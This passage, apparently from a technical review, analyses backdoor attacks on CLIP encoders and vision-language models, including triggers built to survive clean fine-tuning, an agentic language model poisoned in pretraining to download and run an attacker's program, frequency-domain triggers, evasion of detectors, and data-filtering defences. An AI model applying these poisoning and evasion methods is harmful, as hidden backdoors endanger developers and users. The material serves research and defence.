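BadCLIP, published in 2023, was designed to withstand this kind of fine-tuning. Its attacker starts from a pretrained CLIP and optimises a patch until the embeddings of triggered images lie near those of the target's captions and photographs. The poisoned pairs then need to change the weights only slightly, so later training has less to undo. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 92.5 per cent.

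BadCLIP++ extends this design by replacing the patch with a black-and-white block like a QR code, placed at random and covering about 0.5 per cent of the image. The block's sharp edges make it the opposite of a low-frequency trigger. The attacker also inserts the target phrase into the original caption, rather than replacing the caption with "a photo of a banana", so the image and text still largely match.

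The mixed captions are harder to detect but weaken the backdoor, and the remaining steps compensate for this. While optimising the block, the attacker pulls the vectors of all triggered images into a tight cluster and moves its centre towards the centre of the vectors of real banana photographs. The attacker then selects the 1,500 captions that, once altered, lie closest on average to the target's description.

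Two more steps require control of the training. One adds a loss term that keeps triggered images aligned with their altered captions. The other, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for normal performance. This probably also protects the backdoor by pushing it into weights that clean training changes little.

Liang and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured the attack success rate (ASR) after each. CleanCLIP, in the last column, is a defence that also retrains the model on clean pairs.

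| Version | Attacker controls | Before further training | After clean fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Data | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |
| BadCLIP with mixed captions | Data | 63.2% | 51.4% | 24.0% |
| Clustering and centring added | Data | 91.8% | 89.6% | 66.2% |
| Caption selection added | Data | 98.9% | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| Full BadCLIP++ | Data and training | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

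An attacker who can only poison data therefore gains little durability over the 2023 attack, and does somewhat worse than it against CleanCLIP. The near-perfect figures come from the setting where the attacker trains the model and then shares it. Even in the data-only versions, the poisoned pairs were used in ten further passes of training on an already pretrained CLIP, so the results do not represent pretraining from scratch.

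Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of the backdoor's persistence. Let $m$ be the distance between the centre of the target class and the centre of the other classes, and $\varepsilon$ the largest possible distance between the centre of the triggered images and that of the target class. They prove that the clean and backdoor gradients do not oppose each other if

$$
m>\kappa(G)\,\varepsilon
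$$

where $\kappa(G)$ describes how unevenly changes to the weights translate into changes of the features, and equals 1 when they do so evenly. If triggered images lie almost on top of real banana photographs, a step that keeps bananas apart from other things keeps the triggered images there too. Combined with the earlier bound, this means that a small enough clean step does not raise the backdoor loss.

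The proof makes the strong assumptions that the features change smoothly with the weights, that the loss aligning triggered images with their captions is already very small, and that the weights stay in the region where it is small. The result covers one step at a time, with a sufficiently low learning rate. The paper's abstract describes it as a bound on the ASR, but the inequality concerns the backdoor loss, which is related to the ASR but does not determine it.

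Their measurements fit the theory only loosely. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.035, an angle of about 88 degrees, and it was positive in 75 per cent of batches. For the original BadCLIP, the average was about zero. The highest curvature they measured was $1.6\times10^5$, about half of BadCLIP's. If the two gradients are equally long, the bound guarantees no loss of the backdoor only for learning rates below

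$$
\frac{2\times0.0349}{1.6\times10^{5}}\approx4\times10^{-7}
$$

The attack's own training used a rate of $10^{-6}$. The flat region and the tight cluster may still explain why the backdoor lasts, but the proof does not guarantee that it will last through ordinary training. In addition, both gradients in the theorem come from CLIP's contrastive loss, whereas in instruction tuning the encoder's gradient comes from the language model's answers. Nobody has shown that this gradient would align with the backdoor's in the same way.

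An attacker can also measure which modules change least during fine-tuning and plant the backdoor only there. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) does this to vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and output a robot's movements. After users fine-tuned the models on clean data, the ASR averaged 95.3 per cent on the simulated robot tasks of the LIBERO benchmark and 79.8 per cent on real robots. An earlier attack, BadVLA, reached 31.7 and 36.6 per cent. This setting is closer to instruction tuning than the CLIP experiments are, because the models act on both images and instructions, but the attacker starts from a model that has already finished pretraining.

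### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

In *Poison-then-Hide*, the attacker releases an encoder that does not respond to the trigger until the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. The attacker cannot influence this fine-tuning but must know roughly what the victim will use the encoder for, and collects a small dataset similar to the victim's.

The attack has three stages. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on this dataset, to imitate what victims might do, and optimises a faint trigger against them. One loss term rewards the trigger for producing the target class in the fine-tuned copies, and another penalises it for doing so in the original model. The result was unreliable with a single copy, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about five.

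The attacker then trains the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, with penalties for departing from the original model. In the last stage, the attacker trains it to score some other class above the target by a margin of 2 whenever the trigger is present. This suppresses the backdoor's output but apparently leaves much of the underlying association in place.

During poisoning, the backdoor reaches an ASR above 90 per cent while accuracy on the ordinary task is still near 20 per cent. Encoders that the attacker kept training until they had learned the task better had a higher ASR after the victim's fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). *Poison-then-Hide* argues that joint training puts the backdoor in the same features as the task, so fine-tuning for the task does not overwrite it.

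Earlier attacks lacked this protection. Latent Backdoor, from 2019, works only if the victim freezes the layers that contain the backdoor. The attacker gives triggered images the same internal features as the target class, so any classifier the victim adds on top treats the two alike. When the victim trained every layer, those features shifted and the ASR fell from 99 per cent to zero. The attack's requirement is therefore met in a VLM with a frozen encoder but not in one trained in full.

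*Poison-then-Hide* tested whether the attack works when the attacker uses one collection of aerial photographs and the victim fine-tunes on another, UC Merced. The target class was "parking lot". The table counts only images that the model did not assign to that class before the attacker added the trigger, which excludes chance successes.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Images switched to the target | Best earlier targeted attack |
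|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| CLIP | 92.3% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 39.7% | 5.3% |

The conventional ASR was 61 per cent for CLIP and 56 per cent for DINOv2. CLIP's results varied between runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±20 points. CLIP was also harder to attack than ResNet-50 in the other experiments, probably because its features change more during clean fine-tuning. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, the trigger switched 40 per cent of DINOv2's predictions to "no tumour".

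The attack failed when the victim's data differed more from the data the attacker had prepared for. A backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers changed the classification of 45 per cent of such images, but after the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, it changed only 0.04 per cent. The backdoor can also disappear if most of the poisoned pictures reappear in the victim's data with correct labels. In one small experiment with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the attack success rate was still 55 per cent after training that updated only 2.5 per cent of the parameters.

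These are all classification tests, and none involves a language model or instruction tuning. An attacker targeting a VLM would have to simulate the tuning of a complete model several times, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning small classifiers. They would also have to choose a target that appears across a much broader mixture of questions and images.

The choice of trigger matters for the same reason. When the attacker used a fixed sine wave or random noise instead of the optimised trigger, the ASR was high after poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased the effect. Together with SIG's failure with a new classifier, this suggests that a smooth pattern chosen in advance may not last. Optimising a low-frequency pattern against simulated victims might help, but *Poison-then-Hide* limits only how much each pixel changes, not the pattern's frequency.

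The attack also faced seven defences, mostly with ResNet-50 as the encoder.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small trigger for each class | Flagged one of five fine-tuned models, with the wrong class, and none before fine-tuning |
| DECREE | Searches for a pattern that makes different images look alike to the encoder | Flagged none |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images | ASR 60% if done before fine-tuning; 20% if done afterwards, with accuracy down from 93% to 62% |
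| MIMIC | Trains a cleaned encoder with the help of a reference encoder | ASR below 4%, rising to as much as 47% after clean fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects images that a decoder reconstructs poorly | Rejected 79–89% of clean images as well |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggered images and retrains with correct labels | ASR 81.5% after clean fine-tuning |
| CLIP-Inspector | Searches for the trigger in CLIP models, using unrelated images | Flagged all five CLIP models and cut the ASR to 2%, with 95% clean accuracy |

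Further clean training restored much of the backdoor after Fine-Pruning as well, raising the ASR from 20 to 48 per cent. A developer who tests and cleans an encoder before tuning it can therefore still end up with a working backdoor. CLIP-Inspector is the exception, but it works only on CLIP.

BadBone, an attack described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, also stays dormant until the victim customises the model, in this case by prompt learning, which learns a small addition to the input. Before customisation, the trigger succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time in one test, the same as in a clean model. Afterwards, it succeeded about 99 per cent of the time in standard image tests. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six poisoned models as clean. The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows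 the provider's recommended way of matching the model's outputs to the new task's labels.

### Poisoned pretraining followed by clean tuning in language models

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the whole sequence from poisoned pretraining to clean tuning on text. They pretrained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When the trigger appears, the backdoored model runs a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

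One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker has to place where the model will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can occur naturally on that company's computers. The table gives the ASR for each model size after all the clean training. Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt ran the command.

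| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The 92.7 per cent figure is not comparable with the ASRs of image attacks, which count one attempt per input. If every prompt had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would correspond to a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt. Because prompts differ, the true average is at least that and could be much higher. The same calculation for the rare string gives at least 0.35 per cent per attempt.

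Clean training barely weakened the backdoor. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the ASR was 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning, 91.3 per cent after training on human preferences and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The ASR was low before instruction tuning, although the attacker had done nothing to conceal the backdoor, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which it would run commands. Instruction tuning made the backdoor usable by teaching the model that format. Without the trigger, the backdoored models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard tests.

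Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, generally worked better than imitations of a conversation in which the model obeyed the trigger. Hu and colleagues reason that a stated rule can guide behaviour in formats that the attacker never saw. Larger models were also more vulnerable. Carlini and Terzis had found the same pattern in much smaller networks trained on images and captions. The largest model sometimes still ran the command when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned.

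The result makes it more plausible that a backdoor planted in an encoder's pretraining could survive instruction tuning, but the two cases differ. A language model learns to predict the next token in both pretraining and instruction tuning. A vision encoder usually learns to match images with captions in pretraining, and if the developer trains it further, the training signal comes from a different task. Resizing and cropping can also alter an image trigger, whereas a text trigger reaches the model intact.

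A VLM can also inherit a backdoor from its language model, even if its encoder is clean. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a VLM whose language model already responds to a secret word. The projector maps images into the same vector space as words, so the attacker can search for a small change to an image that makes one of its vectors match the secret word's. The altered image then sets off the text backdoor even though the user's question contains no trigger. The attacker needs the model's weights and the secret word but changes no weights, so freezing the encoder offers no protection.

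## Low-frequency triggers measured in finished vision-language models

Most tests of smooth triggers have used image classifiers. Prodhan and colleagues tested a frequency-based trigger in complete VLMs that write captions and answer questions. Their attack, FreqDoor, plants the backdoor by training only the projector on altered examples. The vision encoder is an ordinary pretrained one that was never trained on the trigger. The results show how a finished VLM can respond to such a trigger, but not whether an attacker could plant the backdoor in pretraining.

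### How FreqDoor alters a photograph

The attacker picks one other image, the trigger source, and mixes part of its amplitude spectrum into every photograph that should carry the trigger. Let $A_c$ be the photograph's amplitudes, $A_s$ those of the source, and $M$ a mask that is 1 for the selected frequencies and 0 elsewhere. The new amplitudes are

$$
\widetilde{A}=(1-M)\,A_c+M\left[(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s\right]
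$$

where $\alpha$ is the mixing ratio, 0.15 by default. If a selected wave has an amplitude of 40 in the photograph and 100 in the source, the new amplitude is 49. The attacker then combines the new amplitudes with the photograph's own phases and converts the result back to pixels.

FreqDoor makes some waves stronger or weaker but does not change their phases. The phases largely determine where outlines fall, so the scene stays recognisable. The dog is still on the lawn, and only the shading and contrast change a little.

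*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) had used the same formula to attack medical image analysis, where positions matter more than in captioning. In one test, a backdoored model outlined kidney tumours in CT scans, and the trigger was meant to make it mark tumour as healthy organ. The model did so for 71 per cent of tumour pixels, compared with 22 per cent for a trigger that slightly warps the image and so moves its outlines. At mixing ratios above 0.2, however, *FIBA*'s trigger left abnormal shading in the scans.

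FreqDoor changes the strengths of a photograph's waves but keeps their phases, so the pattern it adds differs from one photograph to the next, whereas SIG adds the same sine-wave stripes to every image. A model attacked with FreqDoor therefore has to recognise a shift in wave strengths, which is less distinctive than a fixed pattern. In Feng and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier, mixing in the spectrum of a photograph other than the trigger image also set off the backdoor 83 per cent of the time. Training on such images with their correct labels cut this to 7 per cent. Prodhan and colleagues describe no training of this kind and no test with other source photographs.

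### Attack success on three models

The attacker in FreqDoor has full access to the VLM, freezes the encoder and the language model, and trains the projector on examples of which 40 per cent are altered and the rest clean. The altered share is 4,000 times the 0.01 per cent that Carlini and Terzis needed for their patch backdoor in CLIP. One part of the loss rewards correct answers to clean images, and another rewards answers that include the attacker's phrase in an otherwise accurate description of a triggered image. A third keeps the predicted words close in meaning to the training answers.

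The victim models were BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA. LLaVA passes image features to the language model through a small projector, while the other two condense them first with a larger module, the Q-Former. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on two captioning datasets, Flickr8k and COCO, and two visual question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and OK-VQA.

| Model | Flickr8k | COCO | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
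|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

Prodhan and colleagues attribute the lower success rates on COCO to its more varied pictures and captions. Six of the seven older attacks in their comparison, including a plain patch and a blended picture, had success rates between 91.5 and 100 per cent on COCO with BLIP-2. These were somewhat higher than the frequency trigger's rate. The seventh attack, BadEncoder, never succeeded.

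The rest of the answer remained largely accurate. Once Prodhan and colleagues removed the attacker's phrase from the answers, the trigger lowered scores on the question sets by at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Caption scores fell more, with InstructBLIP's score on METEOR, a measure of similarity to human captions, dropping from 0.60 to 0.51 on Flickr8k. The paper does not list the three models' scores before the attack, so the backdoor's effect on clean performance is unknown.

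These results show that a clean encoder must pass on enough information about the altered spectrum for the projector to detect it, since the projector gets all its information about the image from the encoder. An attacker who poisons pretraining would therefore only have to teach the encoder to link such a change to a target, not to detect it from scratch.

### Compression and blur

To test whether the trigger survives ordinary image processing, Prodhan and colleagues compressed or blurred the triggered images before showing them to the models.

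| Model and dataset | No processing | JPEG compression | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| BLIP-2, COCO | 89.3% | 55.9% | 57.6% |
| InstructBLIP, Flickr8k | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| InstructBLIP, COCO | 83.6% | 59.1% | 75.4% |
| LLaVA, Flickr8k | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 54.5% | 51.6% | 9.8% |

LLaVA's collapse under blur is hard to explain if the model relied on the trigger's lowest-frequency waves. In an image 224 pixels wide, a Gaussian blur with a width of about $42/k$ pixels halves the amplitude of a wave with $k$ cycles. A width of 1 pixel halves a 42-cycle wave, but halving a 2-cycle wave takes a width of 21 pixels, which would leave few objects recognisable. Prodhan and colleagues do not state the width they used. Unless it was very large, the lowest-frequency waves reached LLaVA almost intact, and its projector probably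 depended on higher-frequency ones.

Another possibility is that blur itself disrupts LLaVA. Blurring changes the features of the whole photograph, and the projector may have learned to recognise the trigger only on sharp pictures. Blurring the photographs before adding the trigger would separate the two explanations. If the backdoor then worked, the blur must have been destroying part of the trigger. Prodhan and colleagues did not run this test.

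BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP kept at least 60 per cent of their original attack success rate under blur, so they probably depended more on low frequencies than LLaVA did. The trigger is still less robust than the three-coefficient trigger of Qiao and colleagues, which worked on an image classifier 98.5 per cent of the time after a mild blur.

### Frequency bands and the strength of the trigger

Prodhan and colleagues also restricted the trigger to the low, middle or high frequencies. They changed only the test images, without retraining the models, which had already learned the full trigger. The table adds the typical change per colour value, calculated from the PSNR, in brightness levels out of 255.

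| Band | PSNR | Typical change | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29.2 dB | 8.8 levels | 56.0% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Middle | 45.6 dB | 1.3 levels | 0.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| High | 47.7 dB | 1.1 levels | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

They conclude that the backdoor responds mainly to low frequencies, but the low-band images also carried a much stronger trigger. The altered energy, the sum of the squared changes, was about 43 times as large in the low band as in the middle band (a difference of 16.4 dB) and about 70 times as large as in the high band. The middle-band and high-band triggers changed most pixels by little more than rounding brightness to whole levels does.

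The imbalance follows from the 1/f rule. FreqDoor changes the amplitude of each selected wave by $\alpha(A_s-A_c)$, and both $A_s$ and $A_c$ are usually large at low frequencies and small at high ones. If a photograph and the source both follow the rule, the mixing changes a 2-cycle wave about 28 times as much as a 56-cycle wave. The difference between whole bands is smaller because there are more waves at high frequencies, but low frequencies still change more.

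In a separate experiment, Prodhan and colleagues measured how strongly the attack success rate depends on trigger strength by keeping the mask fixed and varying the mixing ratio at test time.

| Mixing ratio | PSNR | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 33 dB | 24.4% | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.15 | about 28 dB | 89.6% | 84.4% | 46.8% |
| 0.25 | about 24 dB | 99.2% | 94.0% | 55.2% |
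| 0.35 | about 21 dB | 99.2% | 92.0% | 54.0% |

At 33 dB, the backdoor already failed more than half the time. The middle-band and high-band images had roughly 19 and 30 times less altered energy than the 33 dB images, so one would expect the backdoor to fail on them whichever frequencies were altered.

A fair comparison would give all three bands the same strength, which FreqDoor's formula cannot do. If the band test used the default ratio of 0.15, the middle band would need a ratio of about 0.99 to match the low one, which would almost completely replace its amplitudes with the source's. The high band would need 1.26, which is more than a full replacement. A fair test would have to add the waves directly, as in SIG, and train a separate model for each band.

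Feng and colleagues trained a separate model for a high-frequency version of their attack. Its ASR was 98.4 per cent, against 99.5 per cent for the low-frequency version, and accuracy on clean images was about one point lower. They attacked a skin-lesion classifier trained with labels, but the result suggests that the failure of FreqDoor's high band is weak evidence about what a model can learn.

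The full trigger may also extend beyond its mask. The formula leaves frequencies outside the mask unchanged, but Prodhan and colleagues mention a separate mixing ratio for that region, which they held constant. The PSNR values fit this. If only the masked frequencies changed, cutting the ratio inside the mask from 0.15 to 0.05 would reduce the altered energy ninefold and raise the PSNR by 9.5 dB, but it rose by about 5 dB. Some of the change apparently doesn't depend on that ratio. If that part contains higher frequencies, it could be what the blur removed from LLaVA's images.

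The lowest band may include zero frequency, which is the average brightness of each colour. Mixing would then shift a photograph's overall brightness and tint 15 per cent of the way towards the source's. If the photograph averages 0.3 and the source 0.7, the shift is 0.06, or about 15 levels out of 255, which alone gives a PSNR of about 24 dB. Part of what the models recognise may therefore be a uniform tint rather than a pattern. Contrastive learning on images alone uses heavy augmentation, which teaches encoders to ignore such changes, so a tint would be a poor trigger to plant that way.

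### Three detectors

Prodhan and colleagues tried three established detectors on the triggered images. Each detector scores images by how suspicious they are. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Spectral Signatures collects the model's internal features for many images, finds the direction in which they vary most, and flags the images that lie furthest along it. This works if the triggered images form a distinct group. Beatrix records which internal activations tend to be strong together in clean images and flags images that depart from that pattern. STRIP overlays other pictures on the input and checks whether the output changes. The output for a clean image changes, but the output for a backdoored one may stay the same because the trigger is still there.

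The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of triggered images caught at a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of clean ones.

| Detector | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.58 (12%) | 0.49 (4%) | 0.46 (8%) |
| Beatrix | 0.99 (58%) | 0.81 (22%) | 0.58 (5%) |
| STRIP | 0.87 (60%) | 0.84 (51%) | 0.43 (34%) |

Spectral Signatures was close to chance on all three models. The other two methods worked best on BLIP-2, where the backdoor was most reliable, and failed on LLaVA. On LLaVA, STRIP flagged 34 per cent of the triggered images and 53 per cent of the clean ones at the same threshold.

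The two figures for Beatrix on BLIP-2 are inconsistent. A detector that catches only 58 per cent of triggered images when it flags 5 per cent of clean ones can have an AUROC of at most 0.979, even if it is perfect at every looser threshold. The reported AUROC of 0.99 may come from a different set of images. The inconsistency doesn't affect the broad finding that Beatrix detects the trigger far better in BLIP-2 than in LLaVA.

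STRIP's mixed results plausibly arise because laying a second picture over the input at equal weight roughly halves the trigger's change to the spectrum. A weaker trigger often fails, as the mixing test showed, and the output then varies as it would for a clean image. FIBA's trigger also evaded STRIP, and Feng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger preserving the image's phase.

### Stripes and blended pictures in a benchmark

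*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares twelve attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It fine-tunes the projector and the language model on about 20,000 clean examples plus a small number of poisoned ones, with the encoder frozen. Two of the image triggers contain low frequencies. SIG adds a sine wave with a frequency of 6 and a strength of 40 brightness levels. Blended overlays a Hello Kitty picture on the photograph at 20 per cent opacity, which adds gradual changes as well as the cartoon's outlines.

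The attacker has five goals. The table covers three: making the model refuse every request, making it append a fixed phrase to its answer, and making it describe the Mona Lisa whatever the image shows.

| Model and share poisoned | Trigger | Refusal | Added phrase | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 1% | SIG | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 1% | Blended | 97.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 1% | SIG | 14.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
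| Qwen2.5-VL, 1% | Blended | 64.3% | 29.9% | 72.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 5% | SIG | 98.8% | 99.8% | 92.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 5% | Blended | 99.4% | 97.3% | 98.1% |

The paper attributes SIG's failure at a 1 per cent poisoning rate to the models' robustness to frequency-domain triggers, but SIG worked almost every time at 5 per cent, which contradicts this explanation. Similarly, with the refusal goal, the success rate of a small noise patch, which is not a frequency trigger, rose from 0 to 99 per cent. About 200 poisoned examples were evidently too few for either trigger, and 1,000 were enough.

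SIG at 5 per cent is the clearest published case of a low-frequency trigger controlling a finished VLM. Its sine wave has 6 cycles across the image, and the encoder stayed frozen. The wave's amplitude of 40 levels gives a PSNR of about 19 dB, so most people would see the stripes on a plain background. The attacker poisoned the instruction-tuning data, whereas a backdoor from pretraining would have to survive tuning on clean data.

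Text triggers needed less poisoning than image triggers. At 1 per cent poisoning, a single odd word in the question had a success rate of 98 to 100 per cent for both models on the three goals in the table. When the poisoned examples contained both a word and an image patch, the models mostly learned the word. In LLaVA-1.5, the word alone then caused a refusal every time, while the patch alone never did. Adding examples that paired only one of the triggers with a normal answer made the backdoor in some models activate only when both were present, but the word remained the stronger trigger.

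*BackdoorVLM* also tested BadVision, Liu and Zhang's encoder attack. With the official code and the Mona Lisa as the target, the attack succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time in LLaVA-1.5, compared with the 100 per cent Liu and Zhang reported. An attack counts as successful in the benchmark only if the answer explicitly names the target's main concept, and a portrait may be harder to imitate than a cat on a carpet. The gap shows that the result for one target doesn't carry over to every other.

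Newer models are also vulnerable to blended pictures. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, fine-tuned InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL with LoRA on five datasets, poisoning 10 per cent of the examples. The Blended trigger's ASR ranged from 85 to 100 per cent. Their detection method, which measures how each model divides its attention between the system instructions, the image and the question, found 93 to 98 per cent of the examples with the blended picture but only 78 to 85 per cent of those with SIG's stripes.

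### When the images change style

An attacker seldom knows what pictures users will submit. To study this problem, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, changed the style of the tuning images with an image generator and then tested on ordinary photographs. They mainly attacked the VLM OpenFlamingo and poisoned 5 per cent of the examples.

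One of their triggers, which they credit to Zeng and colleagues, is called LowFrequency, but the name may be wrong. According to the study's supplement, the trigger uses a 32 by 32 pixel window and the coordinates 31 and 31. If these are positions among the cosine coefficients, counted from zero, they select the highest frequency in the window, a pattern that alternates at nearly every pixel. If they are pixel positions, the trigger's frequency is unclear. In either case, the results are weak evidence about low-frequency triggers.

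The LowFrequency trigger worked on 51 per cent of COCO photographs after tuning on images in an expressionist style, but on only 1 per cent after tuning on images in a muted realist style. The Blended trigger, in this study a faint layer of random noise, worked on 98 to 99 per cent in both cases. When 2 per cent of the tuning images were unaltered photographs and the rest were realist, the LowFrequency trigger's ASR rose from 1 to 67 per cent.

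When the test images were degraded, the same trigger worked 50 per cent of the time after motion blur, 14 per cent after a change in brightness, and 3 per cent with added noise or artificial snow. Blended worked at least 95 per cent of the time in every case. The paper attributes these differences to how much a trigger depends on the content of the image. Blended adds the same layer to every image, whereas the paper classes LowFrequency among the triggers that adapt to each one. FreqDoor's trigger also adapts, because it keeps each photograph's phases, so it may share this weakness.

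In Liang and colleagues' results, too, text triggers do not always beat image triggers. With 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, a short string of odd characters in the question reached an attack success rate of 5 per cent in OpenFlamingo, and a string twice as long reached 54 per cent. In a separate test with a larger and more varied tuning set, Blended, an image trigger that covers the whole picture, reached 99.5 per cent on COCO with 0.2 per cent poisoned. Such a trigger can thus be as easy to learn as a textual one, though its strength varies with the model. *BackdoorVLM* reports lower rates for Qwen2.5-VL.

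They suggest limiting the number of weights that instruction tuning may change. When they attacked a version of LLaVA with only 3 million trainable parameters, compared with about a billion in OpenFlamingo, no attack exceeded 3.2 per cent, although they note that extremely high poisoning rates might still succeed. FreqDoor, which also changes only the projector of a LLaVA model, did succeed at a high poisoning rate, reaching 98.4 per cent on Flickr8k with 40 per cent of the examples poisoned. The limit may protect a developer who unknowingly tunes on a few poisoned examples, but not one who downloads a projector that an attacker has trained.

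## Checking the training data and the encoder before use

Developers who pretrain an encoder can search the data for poisoned examples, but those who download one usually get only the weights and have to test how the encoder responds to altered images. Checking the data also doesn't protect against an attacker who alters a cleanly trained encoder.

### Poisoned pairs and their neighbours

A smooth trigger leaves few of the high-frequency traces that Zeng and colleagues' detector relies on, so a check on the spectra of training images may miss it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, instead describes a check on the vectors that CLIP computes for the images.

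CLIP's training pulls images containing the trigger towards the same group of false captions, so their vectors end up close together and far from those of most clean images. In the full dataset, each poisoned image has many others close to it, but in a small random batch it usually has none. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, a batch of 1,024 pairs that contains one poisoned pair has a 90 per cent chance of containing no other. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then clean images that are far away, whereas a clean image usually has similar images nearby.

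Huang and colleagues train CLIP on the suspect data as usual and then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs. For each image they measure the distance $d_k$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the batch's images and captions, with $k=16$. They also test a score that compares this distance with the neighbours' own distances:

$$
\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

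Here $q$ is the image and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. If an image's distance is 0.9 and each neighbour's is 0.6, the score is 1.5. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

They planted backdoors by pretraining CLIP from scratch on 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with "banana" as the target. The table shows how well the plain distance separated poisoned pairs from clean ones. "False alarms" is the share of clean pairs flagged at a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the poisoned pairs.

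| Trigger | ResNet-50: AUROC | False alarms | ViT-B/16: AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.998 | 0.3% | 0.985 | 6.2% |
| SIG's stripes | 0.997 | 0.03% | 0.993 | 0.2% |
| Blended cartoon | 0.998 | 0.03% | 0.997 | 0.1% |
| Colour filter | 0.995 | 0.3% | 0.991 | 1.2% |
| Patch, captions left true | 0.968 | 12.8% | 0.692 | 84.2% |

SIG's stripes are the closest of these to a low-frequency trigger, and the check caught almost all of the images poisoned with them. A smooth trigger should not be harder to find, because the check depends on how the encoder groups the poisoned images, not on how the pattern looks. However, nobody appears to have tested the check on a lower-frequency wave.

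The check is weakest when the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target. The ViT-B/16 encoder barely learned that backdoor (19 per cent attack success rate), but ResNet-50 learned it well (95 per cent). Because detection generally worked better with ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues suggest using that network to clean the data even when the developer wants a different encoder.

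The experiment also adds evidence on whether an attacker can plant stripes in pretraining. With 0.1 per cent of the pairs poisoned, or about 2,300, the attack with stripes succeeded 67 per cent of the time in zero-shot classification with ResNet-50 and 83 per cent with ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues chose the lowest poisoning rates that worked in a coarse search. The patch needed 0.01 per cent with ResNet-50, so the stripes needed roughly ten times as many pairs. They cite an estimate that buying expired web domains to poison 0.01 per cent of a web-scale dataset costs about $10, and that poisoning 0.1 per cent costs about $10,000. They did not build a VLM on these encoders.

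The plain distance separated patch-poisoned pairs from clean ones perfectly at poisoning rates of 1 and 5 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a batch contains about 20 poisoned pairs, enough to fill an image's 16 nearest-neighbour places, so the scarcity of poisoned pairs in a batch does not fully explain why the check works. At 10 per cent the AUROC fell to 0.95, and increasing $k$ to 256 restored it to 1.00.

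### Filtering the data and what it costs

A developer does not know how many pairs an attacker has poisoned, so Huang and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10 per cent of the pairs and retrained CLIP from scratch. The ASR fell from 100 to 0 per cent for the patch and from 67 to 0.2 per cent for the stripes. The colour filter still had an ASR of 9.6 per cent, and an attack that combined three triggers with different targets still had 15 per cent.

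Filtering at this level discards about 230,000 pairs to remove at most 2,300 poisoned ones. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, partly because the discarded pairs included useless ones, such as pictures with the text "this image is no longer available". But these small models classified only about 17 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the test might not reveal a modest loss in a larger encoder.

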